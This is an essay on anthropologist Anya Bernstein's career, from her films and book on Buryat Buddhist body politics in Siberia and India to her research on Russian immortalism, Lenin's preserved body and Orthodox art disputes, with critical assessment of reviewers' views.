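# Anya Bernstein: From Buryat Buddhism to the Anthropology of Russian Immortalism

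## Who is Anya Bernstein, and how did she come to study and film Buryat religion?

Anya Bernstein is a Moscow-educated anthropologist and documentary filmmaker who has been a professor at Harvard University since 2020. Most of her work is ethnography, which means research done by living or working among the people studied, and the writing based on it. Her first book, *Religious Bodies Politic* (2013), is about Buddhists in Siberia and how they have used the bodies of monks and teachers to contest who holds authority. Her second, *The Future of Immortality* (2019), is about Russians who want to abolish death. Unlike the first, it found readers outside anthropology. Her curriculum vitae, dated April 2026, lists reviews of the first book in scholarly journals and adds reviews of the second in *The Times Literary Supplement*, *The Nation* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (Bernstein, 2026).

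Bernstein treats her work on lamas and her work on would-be immortals as connected. In *Anya Bernstein*, an interview with Eugene Kuchinov for the V-A-C Foundation's magazine *Sreda*, she said that the body, time, life and death run through all her work. Immortality was already present metaphorically in her Siberian research, she said, since a lama who dies and comes back in a new body has somehow got past death. Later, while preparing a course on death at the University of Michigan, she started reading about people who mean immortality literally.

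Bernstein uses "immortalism" for movements that seek to end death by human effort, for religious or secular reasons. She needed a broad term because the Russian scene includes religious believers who do not call themselves transhumanists. She also thinks these movements differ enough, even within one country, that they should be called "immortalisms" in the plural.

Transhumanism is the movement to change the human body and mind radically through technology, often to defeat ageing and death. The Russian transhumanists Bernstein met like to say that everyone is terminally ill from ageing. Many hope to be revived through cryonics, the storage of dead bodies or brains in liquid nitrogen, and a few would rather give up their bodies and travel the universe as rays of light.

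Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian librarian and philosopher, proposed the Common Cause, a project in which humanity would unite to resurrect everyone who has ever died. He thought people should not wait for the Last Judgment and could avoid it by carrying out the project. His present-day followers, the Fedorovians, are mostly Orthodox Christians, and they insist on resurrecting everyone, and all at the same time.

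Bernstein's career began a long way from any of this, with a people who had just got their temples back.

### The Buryats

The Buryats are a Mongolic people of southern Siberia, many of them Buddhist. Their republic, Buryatia, lies east of Lake Baikal and is part of Russia; the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) calls it semiautonomous in its notice of *Religious Bodies Politic*. According to the *Join Me In Shambhala* catalogue page of Bernstein's distributor, Documentary Educational Resources (DER), the Buryats were nomadic herders who practised shamanism until Tibetan lamas converted them in the seventeenth century. (A shaman is a ritual specialist who deals with spirits on other people's behalf.) This brief account makes the conversion sound more complete than it was. *Modern forms of Buryat shaman activity on the Olkhon Island* (Wierucka 2013) describes areas where shamanism has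 survived and remains fairly strong.

Buddhism tied the Buryats to places far outside Russia. They belong to the Gelug school, which is also the Dalai Lama's, and in the early twentieth century some Buryat monks went to Tibet and stayed. In *Anya Bernstein. Religious Bodies Politic*, a review of Bernstein's first book, the anthropologist Nicolas Sihlé places the Buryats between Russia and the larger Mongol and Tibetan Buddhist worlds. She has spent much of her career studying how that position affects them.

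Stalin's campaign against religion nearly ended Buryat Buddhism. Lamas died in prisons and labour camps, temples burned, and a generation grew old knowing little about the faith. The damage to shamanism was harder to see because shamans had fewer buildings to lose. The anthropologist Katherine Metzo, in the introduction to an issue of *Sibirica* on sacred landscapes in Buryatia (volume 7, issue 1), writes that shamans lost their links to their spirits and that Buryats forgot which clan they belonged to. This matters a great deal where clans hold the ceremonies. In the same issue, Zeljko Jokic describes shamans he met in 2005 who remembered nothing after a trance. They first told him that unconscious trance was the only authentic kind, but some later quietly admitted that earlier Buryat shamans could remember their journeys. Jokic blames the loss of this ability on the Soviet years, which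 cut off the higher degrees of initiation.

Buddhism and shamanism both revived from the late 1980s on, but both had too few people who knew what to do. New Buddhist monasteries went up quickly, while training took much longer. A *geshe* degree, the main scholarly qualification in the Gelug school, takes about fourteen years by DER's count, so a young Buryat who left for a monastery in India in the early 1990s could not return with one before the mid-2000s. In the meantime, Tibetan teachers came to help. The shamans had no comparable source of teachers abroad, so they improvised. Justine Buck Quijada, also writing in *Sibirica*, describes two shamans' organisations that began to hold the yearly clan ceremony on behalf of a whole city, including residents who are not Buryat.

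Bernstein made one film about each of these revivals.

### From linguistics to a camera

Bernstein first studied linguistics, at Moscow State University from 1995 to 1997. According to Kuchinov, she also played guitar in a Moscow punk band called Straw Raccoons during those years. She completed a BS in linguistics at Georgetown University in Washington in 1999. She then earned an MA at the University of Manchester in 2001 in visual anthropology, the branch of anthropology that uses film and photography to study how people live.

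The order of her early films suggests that Bernstein came to study the Buryats through her work on Tibetans. *Dharma Kid* (2001) is a twenty-minute study of Tibetan identity in India, which has a large community of Tibetan exiles. Her next film followed two Tibetans who had left that community for Siberia.

*Join Me in Shambhala* (2002) is a thirty-minute film named after the hidden kingdom of Tibetan Buddhist legend. The Royal Anthropological Institute (RAI) catalogues it among the student films of Manchester's Granada Centre for Visual Anthropology. Its main figure is Yeshe Lodoi Rinpoche, an incarnate lama, meaning a Buddhist teacher recognised as the rebirth of an earlier one. In 1993 he and his disciple Tenzin left their home in tropical India to teach Buddhism to the Buryats. Bernstein travels with them from Ulan-Ude, the capital of Buryatia, to remote villages, and Rinpoche narrates.

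The drawback of having Rinpoche narrate is that viewers see Buryat religion through the eyes of the man who has come to restore it. DER even writes that the survival of the faith depends on him, which is a moving premise but probably too simple. Rinpoche's own master in Tibet had been one of those early Buryat pilgrims, so part of what he brought to Siberia in 1993 had come to him from a Buryat teacher. Bernstein herself seems to have grown less comfortable with the idea of a Tibetan rescue, and in 2006 she gave a conference paper titled "Is Siberian Buddhism Really Tibetan?"

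The film won the award for outstanding ethnographic documentation at the Pärnu festival in Estonia in 2002, and festivals from Paris to New Orleans screened it. The Tibetologist Hubert Decleer wrote a review essay on it, "Soundings into the History of the Buddha's Teaching in the Deep North."

In the same year she took the film to a festival in Salekhard, in the Russian Arctic, and read a paper, "Beyond Realism: Representation of Religious Experience in Ethnographic Film", at a seminar there. She published it in Russian in 2008. Anyone who films a ritual faces the problem in the title, because a camera can record what people do but not what they take to be happening, which is usually the point of a ritual. *Join Me in Shambhala* looks like an early attempt to get round this. DER describes it as both a study of Buddhism in Buryatia and a map of Buddhist cosmology, in which scenes of daily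 life alternate with meditations on emptiness and space. This may also explain the choice of Rinpoche as narrator, since he can talk about the part of the ritual that the camera misses.

### The shaman and the tourists

Bernstein's longest film, *In Pursuit of the Siberian Shaman* (2006, 75 minutes), moved from Buddhism to shamanism and from a revered teacher to a much more ambiguous figure. She made it on Olkhon, an island in Lake Baikal that had a large fish-processing plant in Soviet times. The island is now part of a nature preserve and earns most of its money from tourism. She wrote, directed, produced and shot the film herself, according to BorrowDirect's library record, *In pursuit of the Siberian shaman*, and edited it with Dejan Kovačević. Her production company was CineTrance Films, presumably named after *ciné-transe*, the French filmmaker Jean Rouch's word for the state a filmmaker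 falls into while filming a possession ritual.

Bernstein follows a Buryat shaman who performs intimate rituals for local clients and puts on shows at the lake's resorts for Western tourists in search of "primitive" cultures. According to DER's catalogue entry for *In Pursuit of the Siberian Shaman*, misunderstandings between the shaman and visitors play out "usually comically, sometimes disturbingly" against the background of a conflict between local shamans and the Russian Orthodox Church. The entry also raises the question of whether the new shamans are tricksters, magicians, businessmen or cultural activists.

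Bernstein intercuts modern shamanic performances with footage of one from the 1920s. This clever juxtaposition makes it harder to see the resort shows as a recent corruption of something pure, since outsiders were already filming Siberian shamans eighty years earlier. According to the Nordic Anthropological Film Association's catalogue entry for the forty-minute classroom version, *The Shaman Show* (2008), the old footage also raises the question of what stays hidden behind the cinematic image and exposes the gap between Western romantic fantasies and the hardship of indigenous people now. That question applies to Bernstein's own footage as much as to the Soviet footage.

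The long version won second prize and the audience award at Eyes and Lenses IV, an ethnographic film competition in Poland, in 2007. *Visual Anthropology* and *Sacred Hoop*, a magazine about shamanism, both reviewed it. In DER's selection of comments, Dan DiLandro of *Educational Media Reviews Online* recommends it for collections in anthropology and in Asian, European or multicultural studies, and the anthropologist Patty Gray, of the University of Alaska Fairbanks, calls it excellent for the classroom and plans to use it in a course on religion. These comments are decent evidence of the film's audience, but weak evidence of its quality because distributors quote praise.

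In "Remapping Sacred Landscapes", a 2008 article in *Sibirica* (volume 7, issue 2) about the guided tours that a Buryat shaman gives on Olkhon, Bernstein argues that this kind of tourism leads Buryats to articulate their heritage more fully rather than eroding it. This is nearly the opposite of what someone who saw only the film might conclude, that tourism was making a mockery of Buryat religion. Her argument is roughly that a guide has to explain to strangers why a rock or a cape is sacred, and the explanation they will follow is that shamanism is a "genuine world religion" like theirs and the rock is its temple. Once people are used to talking about temples, indigenous activists have political ground on which to claim the sites back. A tour is then a form of social action as well as a way to earn a living, which makes "cultural activist" the strongest of the four answers to the question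 about the new shamans.

The film and the article can both be right. The tourists may misunderstand nearly everything and still learn that the place is a temple, which is enough for the activists' purpose.

It is unclear how far Bernstein's argument applies beyond Olkhon. She bases it on the tours of a single shaman, whom she presents as a paradigmatic example of how Buryats now fashion their identity, but a man who makes his living by explaining his religion to visitors is hardly a typical Buryat. Metzo, in *Sibirica*, describes a contrary case nearby, the sacred mineral springs at Arshan in Buryatia, where residents complain that the water has lost its healing strength. She traces the complaint partly to the way doctors took over healing there in Tsarist and Soviet times, and partly to bottling and tourism. One difference may be that on Olkhon a shaman leads the tour and decides what the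 site means, whereas bottling water requires no such explanation. Later evidence from Olkhon fits Bernstein's argument reasonably well. Wierucka, who did fieldwork there in 2010, found shamans responding both to local people's needs and to the demands of the modern world.

### Fieldwork and a doctorate

By this time Bernstein was working on a doctorate in anthropology at New York University. She had won a pre-dissertation fellowship from the Social Science Research Council in 2004 and spent the summer of 2006 studying Tibetan on a US government language fellowship. A Fulbright fellowship and a grant from the Wenner-Gren Foundation, a private funder of anthropology, then paid for her main fieldwork in 2007–08.

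Bernstein worked in Buryat communities in Siberia and in the Tibetan monasteries in India where some Buryat monks now train, according to *Anya Bernstein*, her profile on her Harvard University department's site. In 2008 she gave conference papers in both countries. In Ulan-Ude she spoke on the revival of Chöd, a practice in which people visualise cutting up their own body and giving it to spirits, and in Jaipur on Buryat Buddhists in India. Studying the religion in both places was sensible because so much of its revival depended on who went to India and who came back.

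Bernstein is a native Russian speaker and reads and speaks Tibetan at an intermediate level, but she does not list Buryat among her languages. This did not prevent her from doing the research, because nearly all Buryats speak Russian. It may have mattered more with elderly villagers than with monks.

In 2009 the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) gave Bernstein a fellowship to finish her dissertation, then titled "Indigenous Cosmopolitans: Mobility, Authority, and a Eurasian Imaginary in Siberian Buddhism". The title joins "indigenous" and "cosmopolitan", which the shaman film's distributor describes as being in long-standing tension. In her account, Buryats had long been at home in a religious world that stretched across Eurasia, so belonging to this small Siberian people could itself make a person cosmopolitan. She described Buryats as reviving those old ties after Soviet rule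 and turning them into new religious movements.

This summary contains little about bodies, which later gave her first book its title and argument. They first appear in the titles of her conference papers in 2009, with "Bodies in Flux", a paper on reincarnation and apprenticeship as ties between countries.

Bernstein received her doctorate from New York University in 2010. She spent the next two years at the University of Michigan as a postdoctoral fellow of the Michigan Society of Fellows and an assistant professor of anthropology and of Asian languages and cultures. Her courses there included an introduction to North Asia called "Shamans, Nomads, and Commissars". Harvard hired her in 2012 as an assistant professor of anthropology and social studies. She became the John L. Loeb Associate Professor of the Social Sciences in 2017 and a full professor in 2020, and she spent the academic year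 2025–26 on leave with research fellowships. She still names visual ethnography among her fields, but she lists no film of her own after *The Shaman Show*.

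## What does "Religious Bodies Politic" argue, and how well does it hold up?

*Religious Bodies Politic* grew out of Bernstein's doctorate. It argues that through the upheavals from the Russian Revolution to the fall of the Soviet Union, Buryats used Buddhist practices of the body to define their relationship to the Russian state and the wider Buddhist world. Bernstein calls this "body politics". The bodies may be living, dead or reborn, and a few exist only in a meditator's imagination. People settle or contest who holds authority by arguing over questions about these bodies, such as whether a corpse has decayed, whose rebirth a child is, or whether monks should be celibate.

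In these arguments, Buryats seek "cultural sovereignty", a people's claim to run its own religious and cultural life without having its own state. Bernstein explained the idea to Darren Byler in an interview that accompanied her 2012 article in *Cultural Anthropology*, *More Alive Than All the Living*. She thinks Buryats make this claim mostly to other Buddhists, among whom they have been marginal, rather than against Moscow.

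The reason is partly historical. Buddhism reached the Buryats late, through Mongolia, and in 1727 a new border between Russia and China cut them off from other northern Mongols. From Catherine the Great onward, Russian governments favoured a self-governing Buryat clergy because they did not want people on a sensitive frontier taking orders from lamas abroad. So an alliance with Russia can strengthen the Buryats' position in relation to Tibetans. That alliance makes the book more interesting than the usual story of a minority resisting a state.

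### The abbot who came back

*Buddhist Body Politics* (Bernstein 2017) describes the best case to follow in detail, which is adapted partly from the book. In the summer of 1927, five Buryat monks reached Lhasa after travelling for more than a year on foot and by camel and yak. Bernstein's sources disagree about the date, and some put the number of monks nearer ten. The monks enrolled in Gomang, a college of Drepung monastery. News of the Soviet campaign against religion probably helped to keep them in Tibet, and within a few decades nearly all held senior positions there.

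One of them, Galsan Lekden, became abbot of Gomang around 1950, the first Buryat to head an important religious institution in Tibet. The Chinese authorities later imprisoned him, and he reportedly died in custody. According to the story, he had shared a cell with a Tibetan monk who planned to escape to Nepal, and had asked whether he could visit him there. The monk assumed Lekden meant after their release and said yes. In 1976 the monk's family in Nepal had a son.

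Agvan Nyima, another of the five pilgrims, started the search for Lekden's rebirth. He had escaped from Tibet, and from 1977 to 1980 he was abbot of the new Gomang, which Tibetan exiles had set up in southern India. In such a search, monks use divination to decide where to look and then test the candidates, for example by asking a small boy to pick out the dead lama's belongings from a group of objects. The search party settled on the boy in Nepal when he was four and brought him to India, where he became Khentrul Rinpoche.

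Bernstein lived at Drepung in India for several months in 2008 and asked him how he understood all this. He told her he had felt nothing special until the monks showed him Lekden's photograph. When they said Lekden had been a Mongol, he felt "a sense of pride for being a Mongol". He learned that Buryats and Mongols were different peoples only in the late 1980s, when the first Buryat pilgrims arrived from the Soviet Union and treated him, still a teenager, as a high lama. From about 2000 he visited Siberia to teach and met his Buryat "relatives".

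Many Buryats believe the pilgrims planned all of this. They think the pilgrims always meant to bring their learning home and, after two revolutions got in the way, arranged to return in Tibetan bodies. Bernstein reports the belief without endorsing it. The events also have a more ordinary explanation, in which a Buryat abbot went looking for his friend, and Buryat visitors later taught a Tibetan boy what being Buryat meant.

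The ordinary explanation doesn't weaken her argument, since Buddhists had used reincarnation to make political ties long before this. The Fourth Dalai Lama, for instance, was a great-grandson of the Mongol ruler Altan Khan. The Buryats were unusual in that they had never developed a formal system for recognising children as reborn lamas, so they acquired Lekden's successor through a Tibetan institution.

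### The disciple who settled in Siberia

A second lineage runs through teaching instead of rebirth. Yelo Rinpoche, the incarnate lama who narrates *Join Me in Shambhala*, was a Tibetan from Lithang, and his previous incarnation was not a Buryat. But one of his main masters at Drepung in Lhasa was Thupten Nyima, another of the 1927 pilgrims. Yelo fled to India after the Dalai Lama's flight there in 1959, and after the Soviet collapse he went to teach in Mongolia. There he looked for his late master's birthplace and learned that it was across the border in Siberia, and that the man he had taken for a Mongol was a Buryat.

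When Buryats asked the Dalai Lama for a teacher, Yelo was glad to go. He learned Buryat, took Russian citizenship and taught at Ivolginsk, the seat of the official Buddhist establishment. After conflicts with its leaders, he opened his own monastery on the edge of Ulan-Ude in 2004.

Bernstein explains that having had a Buryat teacher can make a Tibetan partly Buryat because tantric initiation creates something close to kinship. In this ritual, also called "empowerment", a master passes on the power to practise with a particular deity. In some initiations the disciples imagine that they enter the lama's mouth, pass through his body into the womb of his consort and are born again. People who take an initiation from the same master become "vajra brothers" and "vajra sisters" (the vajra, or thunderbolt, symbolises indestructibility).

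Bernstein calls what rebirth and discipleship have in common "inter-bodiment". She models the term on intertextuality, the idea in literary theory that a text gets its meaning from its relations to other texts. In the same way, a lama's body gains social and political significance because it refers people to other bodies. Rebirth links people through time, as Khentrul's body recalls Lekden's. Discipleship does too, since Buddhists believe that master and pupil knew each other in earlier lives, but it also links people living at the same time.

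Bernstein argues that these ties escape state borders because they give people loyalties no government has authorised. A Buryat who takes an initiation from the Dalai Lama joins a family with members from Brazil to South Africa. Russia keeps the Dalai Lama out because China objects, so Buryats who can afford it travel to India, Europe or the United States to see him.

Sihlé suggests that some of what Bernstein describes as bodies might be better understood as things people talk about using the image of a body. Yelo's tie to his master, for example, could pass for an ordinary intellectual lineage. Bernstein's best evidence comes from the pilgrims she observed at Drepung, whose practices would be hard to describe without referring to bodies. An incarnate lama touches a pilgrim's head or blows gently on their face, and when the pilgrim gets home, other people want to touch them in turn.

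Bernstein also calls these ties "subversive", which is only partly convincing. In the 1920s the network was useful to Soviet officials, who hoped to draw Tibet into their orbit, and the pilgrim traffic stopped when they gave up around 1930. States can also still decide who stays in a country. Zhibalha Rinpoche, another Tibetan whom Buryats regard as the rebirth of one of their own lamas, had been living for much of each year in Tuva, a neighbouring Buddhist republic. Bernstein records in a footnote that Russia deported him in October 2015 at the request of its Federal Security Service. Yelo had a Russian passport, which probably did more to protect him from deportation than having a Buryat master.

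### A drought and the question of roots

Some Tibetans are more welcome in Buryatia than others. Damba Aiusheev, the Khambo Lama (the elected head of the official Buddhist establishment), promotes an "indigenous" Buryat Buddhism that is separate from Tibetan Buddhism and at least equal to it. His opponents reply that there is only one Buddhism. As an incarnate lama, Yelo technically outranks everyone else in the republic, which makes him an awkward rival for Aiusheev.

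In the summer of 2008, Bernstein watched the two camps argue about the weather. Each year Buryats gather at an *oboo*, a cairn that marks the home of the spirits who own the land, and a lama asks them for protection. A successful ritual is supposed to bring rain, but that June was extremely dry.

The pro-Tibetan camp blamed the offerings of meat and vodka, which they thought had crept in from shamanism. One lama quoted a visiting master from India as saying that the spirits were all drunk and could not help anyone. A Buryat nun said a spirit had told her that he was a vegetarian and that nobody had brought him his favourite cottage cheese for a long time. Lamas in the other camp answered that meat and alcohol were Buryat tradition and that prayer turns the vodka into nectar. They said the real problem was that local spirits would not take instructions from foreigners.

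Both camps were wrong about the history, because offerings to wrathful deities in Tibet and Mongolia typically include meat and alcohol too. The spirits' objection to foreigners was about blood, not language, since Buryat lamas also perform the ritual in classical Tibetan. Yet the Tibetans with Buryat "roots" largely escaped it. When Zhibalha made offerings during a dry spell in 2004, heavy rain fell within a couple of days, and local elders took this as proof that one of their own lamas had come home.

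This is Bernstein's most persuasive material, because people are using ideas about bodies in a quarrel they care about. It also complicates her theory. She points out that Buddhist kinship is supposed to make ancestry irrelevant, but here it let Buryats count a few Tibetans as their own while still treating the rest as intruders.

In her introduction, Bernstein contrasts a "closed" Soviet idea of the body with a "permeable" Buddhist one. Sihlé finds this too schematic, since any culture probably has ideas both of things that flow through a body and of boundaries that protect it. Sihlé adds that Bernstein leans on the doctrine that bodies are composite and impermanent, and may neglect the qualities that people think they inherit. The dispute over roots suggests that Sihlé is right, because the anti-Tibetan lamas had such inherited qualities in mind.

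### A corpse and a president

Dashi-Dorzho Itigelov, the last head lama from the time of the Russian empire, died in 1927, the year the pilgrims reached Lhasa. Bernstein (2011), in *The Post-Soviet Treasure Hunt*, describes how lamas from Ivolginsk exhumed him in September 2002, with independent forensic experts present. He was sitting in the lotus position and his body had allegedly not decayed. Rumours soon spread that he was alive. By August 2008 builders were working on a "Palace of Itigelov".

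The "treasure" in the article's title has a special meaning in Tibetan Buddhism, where masters hide texts and sacred objects for a later generation to find at the right time. If Itigelov is a treasure of this kind, Soviet rule did not destroy Buryat Buddhism but only drove part of it underground. Bernstein groups him with the lamas in Buryat stories who refuse to die when Soviet commissars shoot them. Her name for this political use of death and the dead is "necropolitics". (The title of the 2012 article is a Soviet line about Lenin, whose body is also on display.)

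Bernstein's argument requires only that people treat Itigelov's body as evidence, whether or not it is a miracle. Lekden's career and rebirth show what Buryats achieved through Tibet, whereas Itigelov's body suggests that a Buryat master could achieve as much at home, which suits those who want a Buryat Buddhism independent of Tibet.

In August 2009 the Khambo Lama declared Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, to be an emanation of White Tara, a Buddhist goddess. This was probably partly flattery, but Inner Asian Buddhists had long identified powerful rulers with deities, and many had regarded the Russian emperors as emanations of White Tara. The declaration gave Medvedev the emperors' old place in a Buddhist order and renewed the alliance that helps Buryats maintain their position against Tibetans.

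Byler asked Bernstein why Tibetans did not do the same for Hu Jintao, then China's president. She replied that it would be impossible. At least twenty-nine Tibetans had set themselves on fire in the previous twelve months, some explicitly in protest at Hu's policies. She sees both the burnings and the Medvedev declaration as body politics that assert cultural sovereignty under very different conditions. She may be right, but a concept that covers both honouring a president and burning oneself to death in protest is very broad, and local history explains most of each case.

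### Celibate monks and imaginary gifts

Celibacy divides Buryats along similar lines. Buryatia never fully developed a tradition of celibate monks, so those who train in the Tibetan monasteries of India return with a discipline that Buryats do not expect of a lama. In Sihlé's summary of the chapter, they represent a form of authority and masculinity that is both challenging and vulnerable. Some monks told Bernstein that the Tibetans had "failed" to establish their model of monastic education in Buryatia, and blamed the Buryats' "wild" and "nomadic" temperament. This implies that they accepted the Tibetan standard as the higher one.

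The chapter on chöd is the weakest part of the book. Practitioners imagine cutting up their bodies, which become ambrosia offered to all beings. Bernstein connects this to how Russians talk about the federal budget, in which regions are either "donors" or subsidised recipients, and the recipients are always at risk of losing their status as republics. She suggests that chöd is also about who gives and who owes, because its practitioners speak of paying "karmic creditors". The parallel is clever, but it does not show that any practitioners have subsidies in mind.

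Sihlé objects that Bernstein spends pages of this chapter on whether chöd is a "free gift", one that expects no return, and then concludes that the idea is not very relevant because practitioners think they are repaying debts. Sihlé also objects that she relies heavily on one rather elite practitioner, who explained chöd as a gift of Buddhist teaching in reply to a Russian Buddhist who had criticised giving things that nobody can see. Taking this reply as the general meaning of chöd, in Sihlé's view, overlooks that people value the practice as a way to attack their attachment to themselves and to satisfy beings who might otherwise harm them.

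Sihlé is also unhappy with Bernstein's remark that the ritual filled her with a "mixture of fascination and nausea", which recalls the exoticising travel writing she criticises elsewhere in the chapter. He does like her suggestion that some laywomen can reconcile chöd with shamanism, since both involve dealings with spirits. But he doubts that the chapter belongs with the book's political argument. Bernstein partly concedes this, since she leaves open whether life after socialism affected how people understand chöd.

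### What the book could and could not see

*Religious Bodies Politic* won the American Academy of Religion's 2014 Award for Excellence in the Study of Religion, in the analytical-descriptive category. The University of Chicago Press quotes Sonja Luehrmann's review in *Slavic Review*, where she calls it one of the few books that would work equally well in a course on modern Buddhism and in one on Russia or postsocialism.

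The anthropologist Katherine Verdery, in an endorsement for the publisher, goes further and credits the Buryats with challenging both Chinese and Tibetan control over how Buddhism reproduces itself. The Lekden case supports only part of this. Lekden's rebirth bypassed the Chinese state, but a monastery of Tibetan exiles, under a Buryat abbot, found the boy and trained him.

Sihlé also judges the book favourably overall. He calls it original and timely, and praises its transnational approach for connecting what many scholars would consider a minor edge of the Buddhist world to large questions about states and minorities. He welcomes its attention to bodies in a field that has only begun to take material things seriously.

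Sihlé's main reservation is about depth. Bernstein moves between Siberian villages, monasteries in southern India, chöd practitioners in Dharamsala, Russian Buddhist websites and her own memories of growing up in Russia. Sihlé thinks the result is to some extent a string of short, unrelated scenes, often with little social context. Bernstein promises an analysis of "everyday religion" in her introduction, but he finds little about daily religious life outside the chapter on monks and nuns. He also regrets the lack of a general account of how Buryats think about the body, a surprising gap given the book's subject.

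Some of this results from Bernstein's sensible choice to do fieldwork in both Russia and India. An anthropologist who spent those years in a single Buryat village might have met Khentrul Rinpoche on one of his visits, but would have missed how he became Buryat in an Indian monastery. Nobody had published much about the 1927 pilgrims apart from Agvan Nyima's autobiography, so Bernstein pieced their story together largely from interviews in both countries. Her design suits her question, which is how lamas, monks and pilgrims place Buryatia between Russia and Tibet.

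It is much less suited to finding out what Buddhism means to other Buryats, who Sihlé suspects may be the majority. It also has a regional limit. Helen Hundley notes in her 2014 review in *The Russian Review* that most Buryats east of Lake Baikal were Buddhist by the early nineteenth century, but Russian intervention kept Buddhism from becoming dominant to the west. In her epilogue, Bernstein wonders what Buryat life would look like if it were not on the edge of somebody else's world. Sihlé thinks this question remains largely unanswered, though he does not fault the book for that, since Bernstein set out to study the edge.

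## How did research on Buddhist lamas lead her to people who want to abolish death?

Lenin connected the two subjects. Bernstein told Kuchinov that she first learned about Fedorov while writing about Itigelov, a lama whose exhumed body had allegedly not decayed. Local lamas liked to joke that Itigelov was "our Buryat Lenin". Bernstein considers Itigelov much cooler than Lenin because he preserved his own body through religious practice, while Lenin needed scientists.

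Russian politicians made the comparison too. According to the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, the Communist leader Gennady Zyuganov publicly likened Lenin's body to the holy bodies in Orthodox monasteries, and Vladimir Putin later did the same. The lamas could be franker because they were joking, but neither politician wanted to go as far as calling Lenin a saint. The only holy body Zyuganov named was that of Ilya Muromets, whom most Russians know as a legendary warrior, and Putin's press secretary denied that the president had drawn a direct parallel.

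Bernstein then read about Lenin's embalming and found that many people around him had followed Fedorov. One of them may have been Leonid Krasin, the Bolshevik who first proposed freezing the body. This connection led to the idea, which several historians have investigated, that the Bolsheviks preserved Lenin's body so that a later generation could resurrect him.

Bernstein calls herself "agnostic" about this. She says historians have yet to examine the relevant archives, and that anthropologists are intrigued that Russians talk about Lenin's resurrection at all. That stance worked better for Itigelov, whose political importance does not depend on a miracle, than for the Lenin story, which is a claim about what a few officials intended in 1924.

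The known events can be explained without Fedorov's ideas. According to Posle's *Why Isn't Lenin Buried?*, the party at first preserved the body only so that people could say goodbye. It announced long-term preservation on 25 March 1924, and the anatomists started the next day. If they had started later, Lenin would have been buried. The body only gradually became an emblem of immortality. The doctors who carried out the autopsy had also removed his brain and other organs, and Yurchak, in *Lenin's Bodies & Buildings*, quotes a Duma deputy's claim that only a tenth of Lenin is left. Removing the organs seems odd if people expected to bring him back, though perhaps not to a follower of Fedorov, who wanted to rebuild people who had long since turned to dust.

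### From a footnote to KrioRus

Fedorov impressed Bernstein enough that she gave him a long footnote in the introduction to *Religious Bodies Politic*. She told Kuchinov that she then "happily forgot about it for a couple of years". In the meantime she finished her doctorate and moved to Michigan, where the university asked her to develop a standard course on the anthropology of death, and she decided to include immortality.

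While collecting material for the course, she came across a medical anthropologist's article that presented cryonics as a typically American practice. She also learned that the only cryonics company outside the United States, KrioRus, was in Moscow. She met its staff in summer 2013, and one of the first things they told her was to include the Fedorovians in her research. She remembered Fedorov but had not known that he had living followers, and she had not expected cryonicists to send her to them.

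Bernstein's curriculum vitae supports the outline of this story. She taught a senior seminar at Michigan in 2011 called "Anthropology of Death and the Afterlife". "Immortality" replaced "the Afterlife" in the title only in 2016, at Harvard, after she had begun publishing on the subject. The titles are consistent with her account but don't confirm it, since a course could cover cryonics under either one.

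The footnote is harder to date. The book came out in 2013, the year she visited KrioRus, so if she had time to forget the footnote for a couple of years, she must have written it well before publication, perhaps in her dissertation or an early draft. The comparison with Lenin, at least, appeared in the title of her 2012 article, before she went to Moscow.

The evidence for the lamas' joke, the order of her reading and the advice at KrioRus is her own recollection, in an interview she gave at least six years after the visit. The notes to two broadcast interviews, Metacast's *Immortality* (2019), for the BBC programme "Thinking Allowed", and SRB Podcast's *Immortalism and Transhumanism in Russia* (2020), introduce her but don't explain how she found the subject. Still, there is little reason to doubt her account. The part about KrioRus is slightly unflattering, since she had written about Fedorov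 but learned only from a cryonics company that he still had followers.

### A punk prayer, icons and saints' bones

When Bernstein describes this route, she leaves out most of what she was working on at the time. In 2013 and 2014 she published three articles on quarrels about Russian Orthodoxy. In February 2014, more than six months after she met the cryonicists, a biographical note for a New York symposium listed her current project as religion, secularism and visual culture in Russia.

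The first article, "An Inadvertent Sacrifice" (2013), is about the feminist punk group Pussy Riot. On 21 February 2012 five of its members entered the Cathedral of Christ the Saviour in Moscow and performed a song asking the Mother of God to drive Putin away. Guards removed them after 41 seconds, according to Prozorov's *Pussy Riot and the Politics of Profanation*. A court later sentenced three of them to two years in prison, and legislators made it a crime to offend religious feelings.

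Bernstein's article notes that Western coverage mostly relied on familiar oppositions such as free speech against blasphemy, a point Alla Myzelev takes up in a discussion of the group. Those oppositions do not explain why so many secular Russians also disapproved. Bernstein told Kuchinov she was struck by how united the reaction was, on the left as well as the right. Even Marat Guelman, a well-known gallery owner, said that nobody should go to prison for the performance, but that it was wrong to do it in a cathedral and would have been fine in a museum.

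Bernstein's own argument focuses on the women's bodies. She sees the affair as linking the body, sacrifice and sovereignty, with the state exercising its power directly on the bodies of prisoners. Her first book also dealt with body politics, but the roles are different here, because the state displayed its authority by punishing three women, who had not intended to be sacrificed.

In December 2013, shortly before the Winter Olympics in Sochi, an amnesty freed the two women still in prison. Bernstein responded with a blog post, calling forgiveness a "sovereign exception" in its title. The phrase suggests that a ruler shows the same power by lifting a punishment as by imposing it, which makes the amnesty less of a retreat than it looked.

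"The Post-Soviet Art Wars" (2014) discusses a series of disputes that had started earlier. In 1999 prosecutors charged the artist Avdei Ter-Oganyan with inciting religious hatred after he offered to desecrate icons for a fee at a Moscow art fair. In early 2003 the city's Andrei Sakharov Museum hosted the exhibition "Beware, Religion". Orthodox activists vandalised it, and the state eventually put the organisers on trial. *Rocks, Art, and Sex* (2013) discusses the exhibition as a possible sign that "culture wars" had come to Russia.

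Bernstein approaches these cases through "ways of seeing", a phrase from her subtitle, and in a 2013 conference paper on the same trials she wrote of "moral injury". Roughly, the two sides disagree about what they are looking at. An artist may see an icon in a gallery as an image like any other, available for quotation or mockery. An Orthodox believer addresses a saint through the icon, so an attack on it can feel like an attack on the saint. Appealing to free expression will not settle the disagreement, because people who make that appeal already assume that the icon is only an image.

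The third article, *The impossible object* (Bernstein, 2014), is the closest to her work on Itigelov. It examines a court ruling that let the Russian state confiscate the relics of two fourteenth-century saints from the Russian Orthodox Autonomous Church, a small church outside the Moscow Patriarchate. The case raised the questions of whether a dead body can be property and, if so, who owns a saint. If the relics are human remains, it is unclear on what grounds a court can transfer them from one party to another. Treating them as ordinary property makes the transfer easier to justify, but ignores why the parties were fighting over them.

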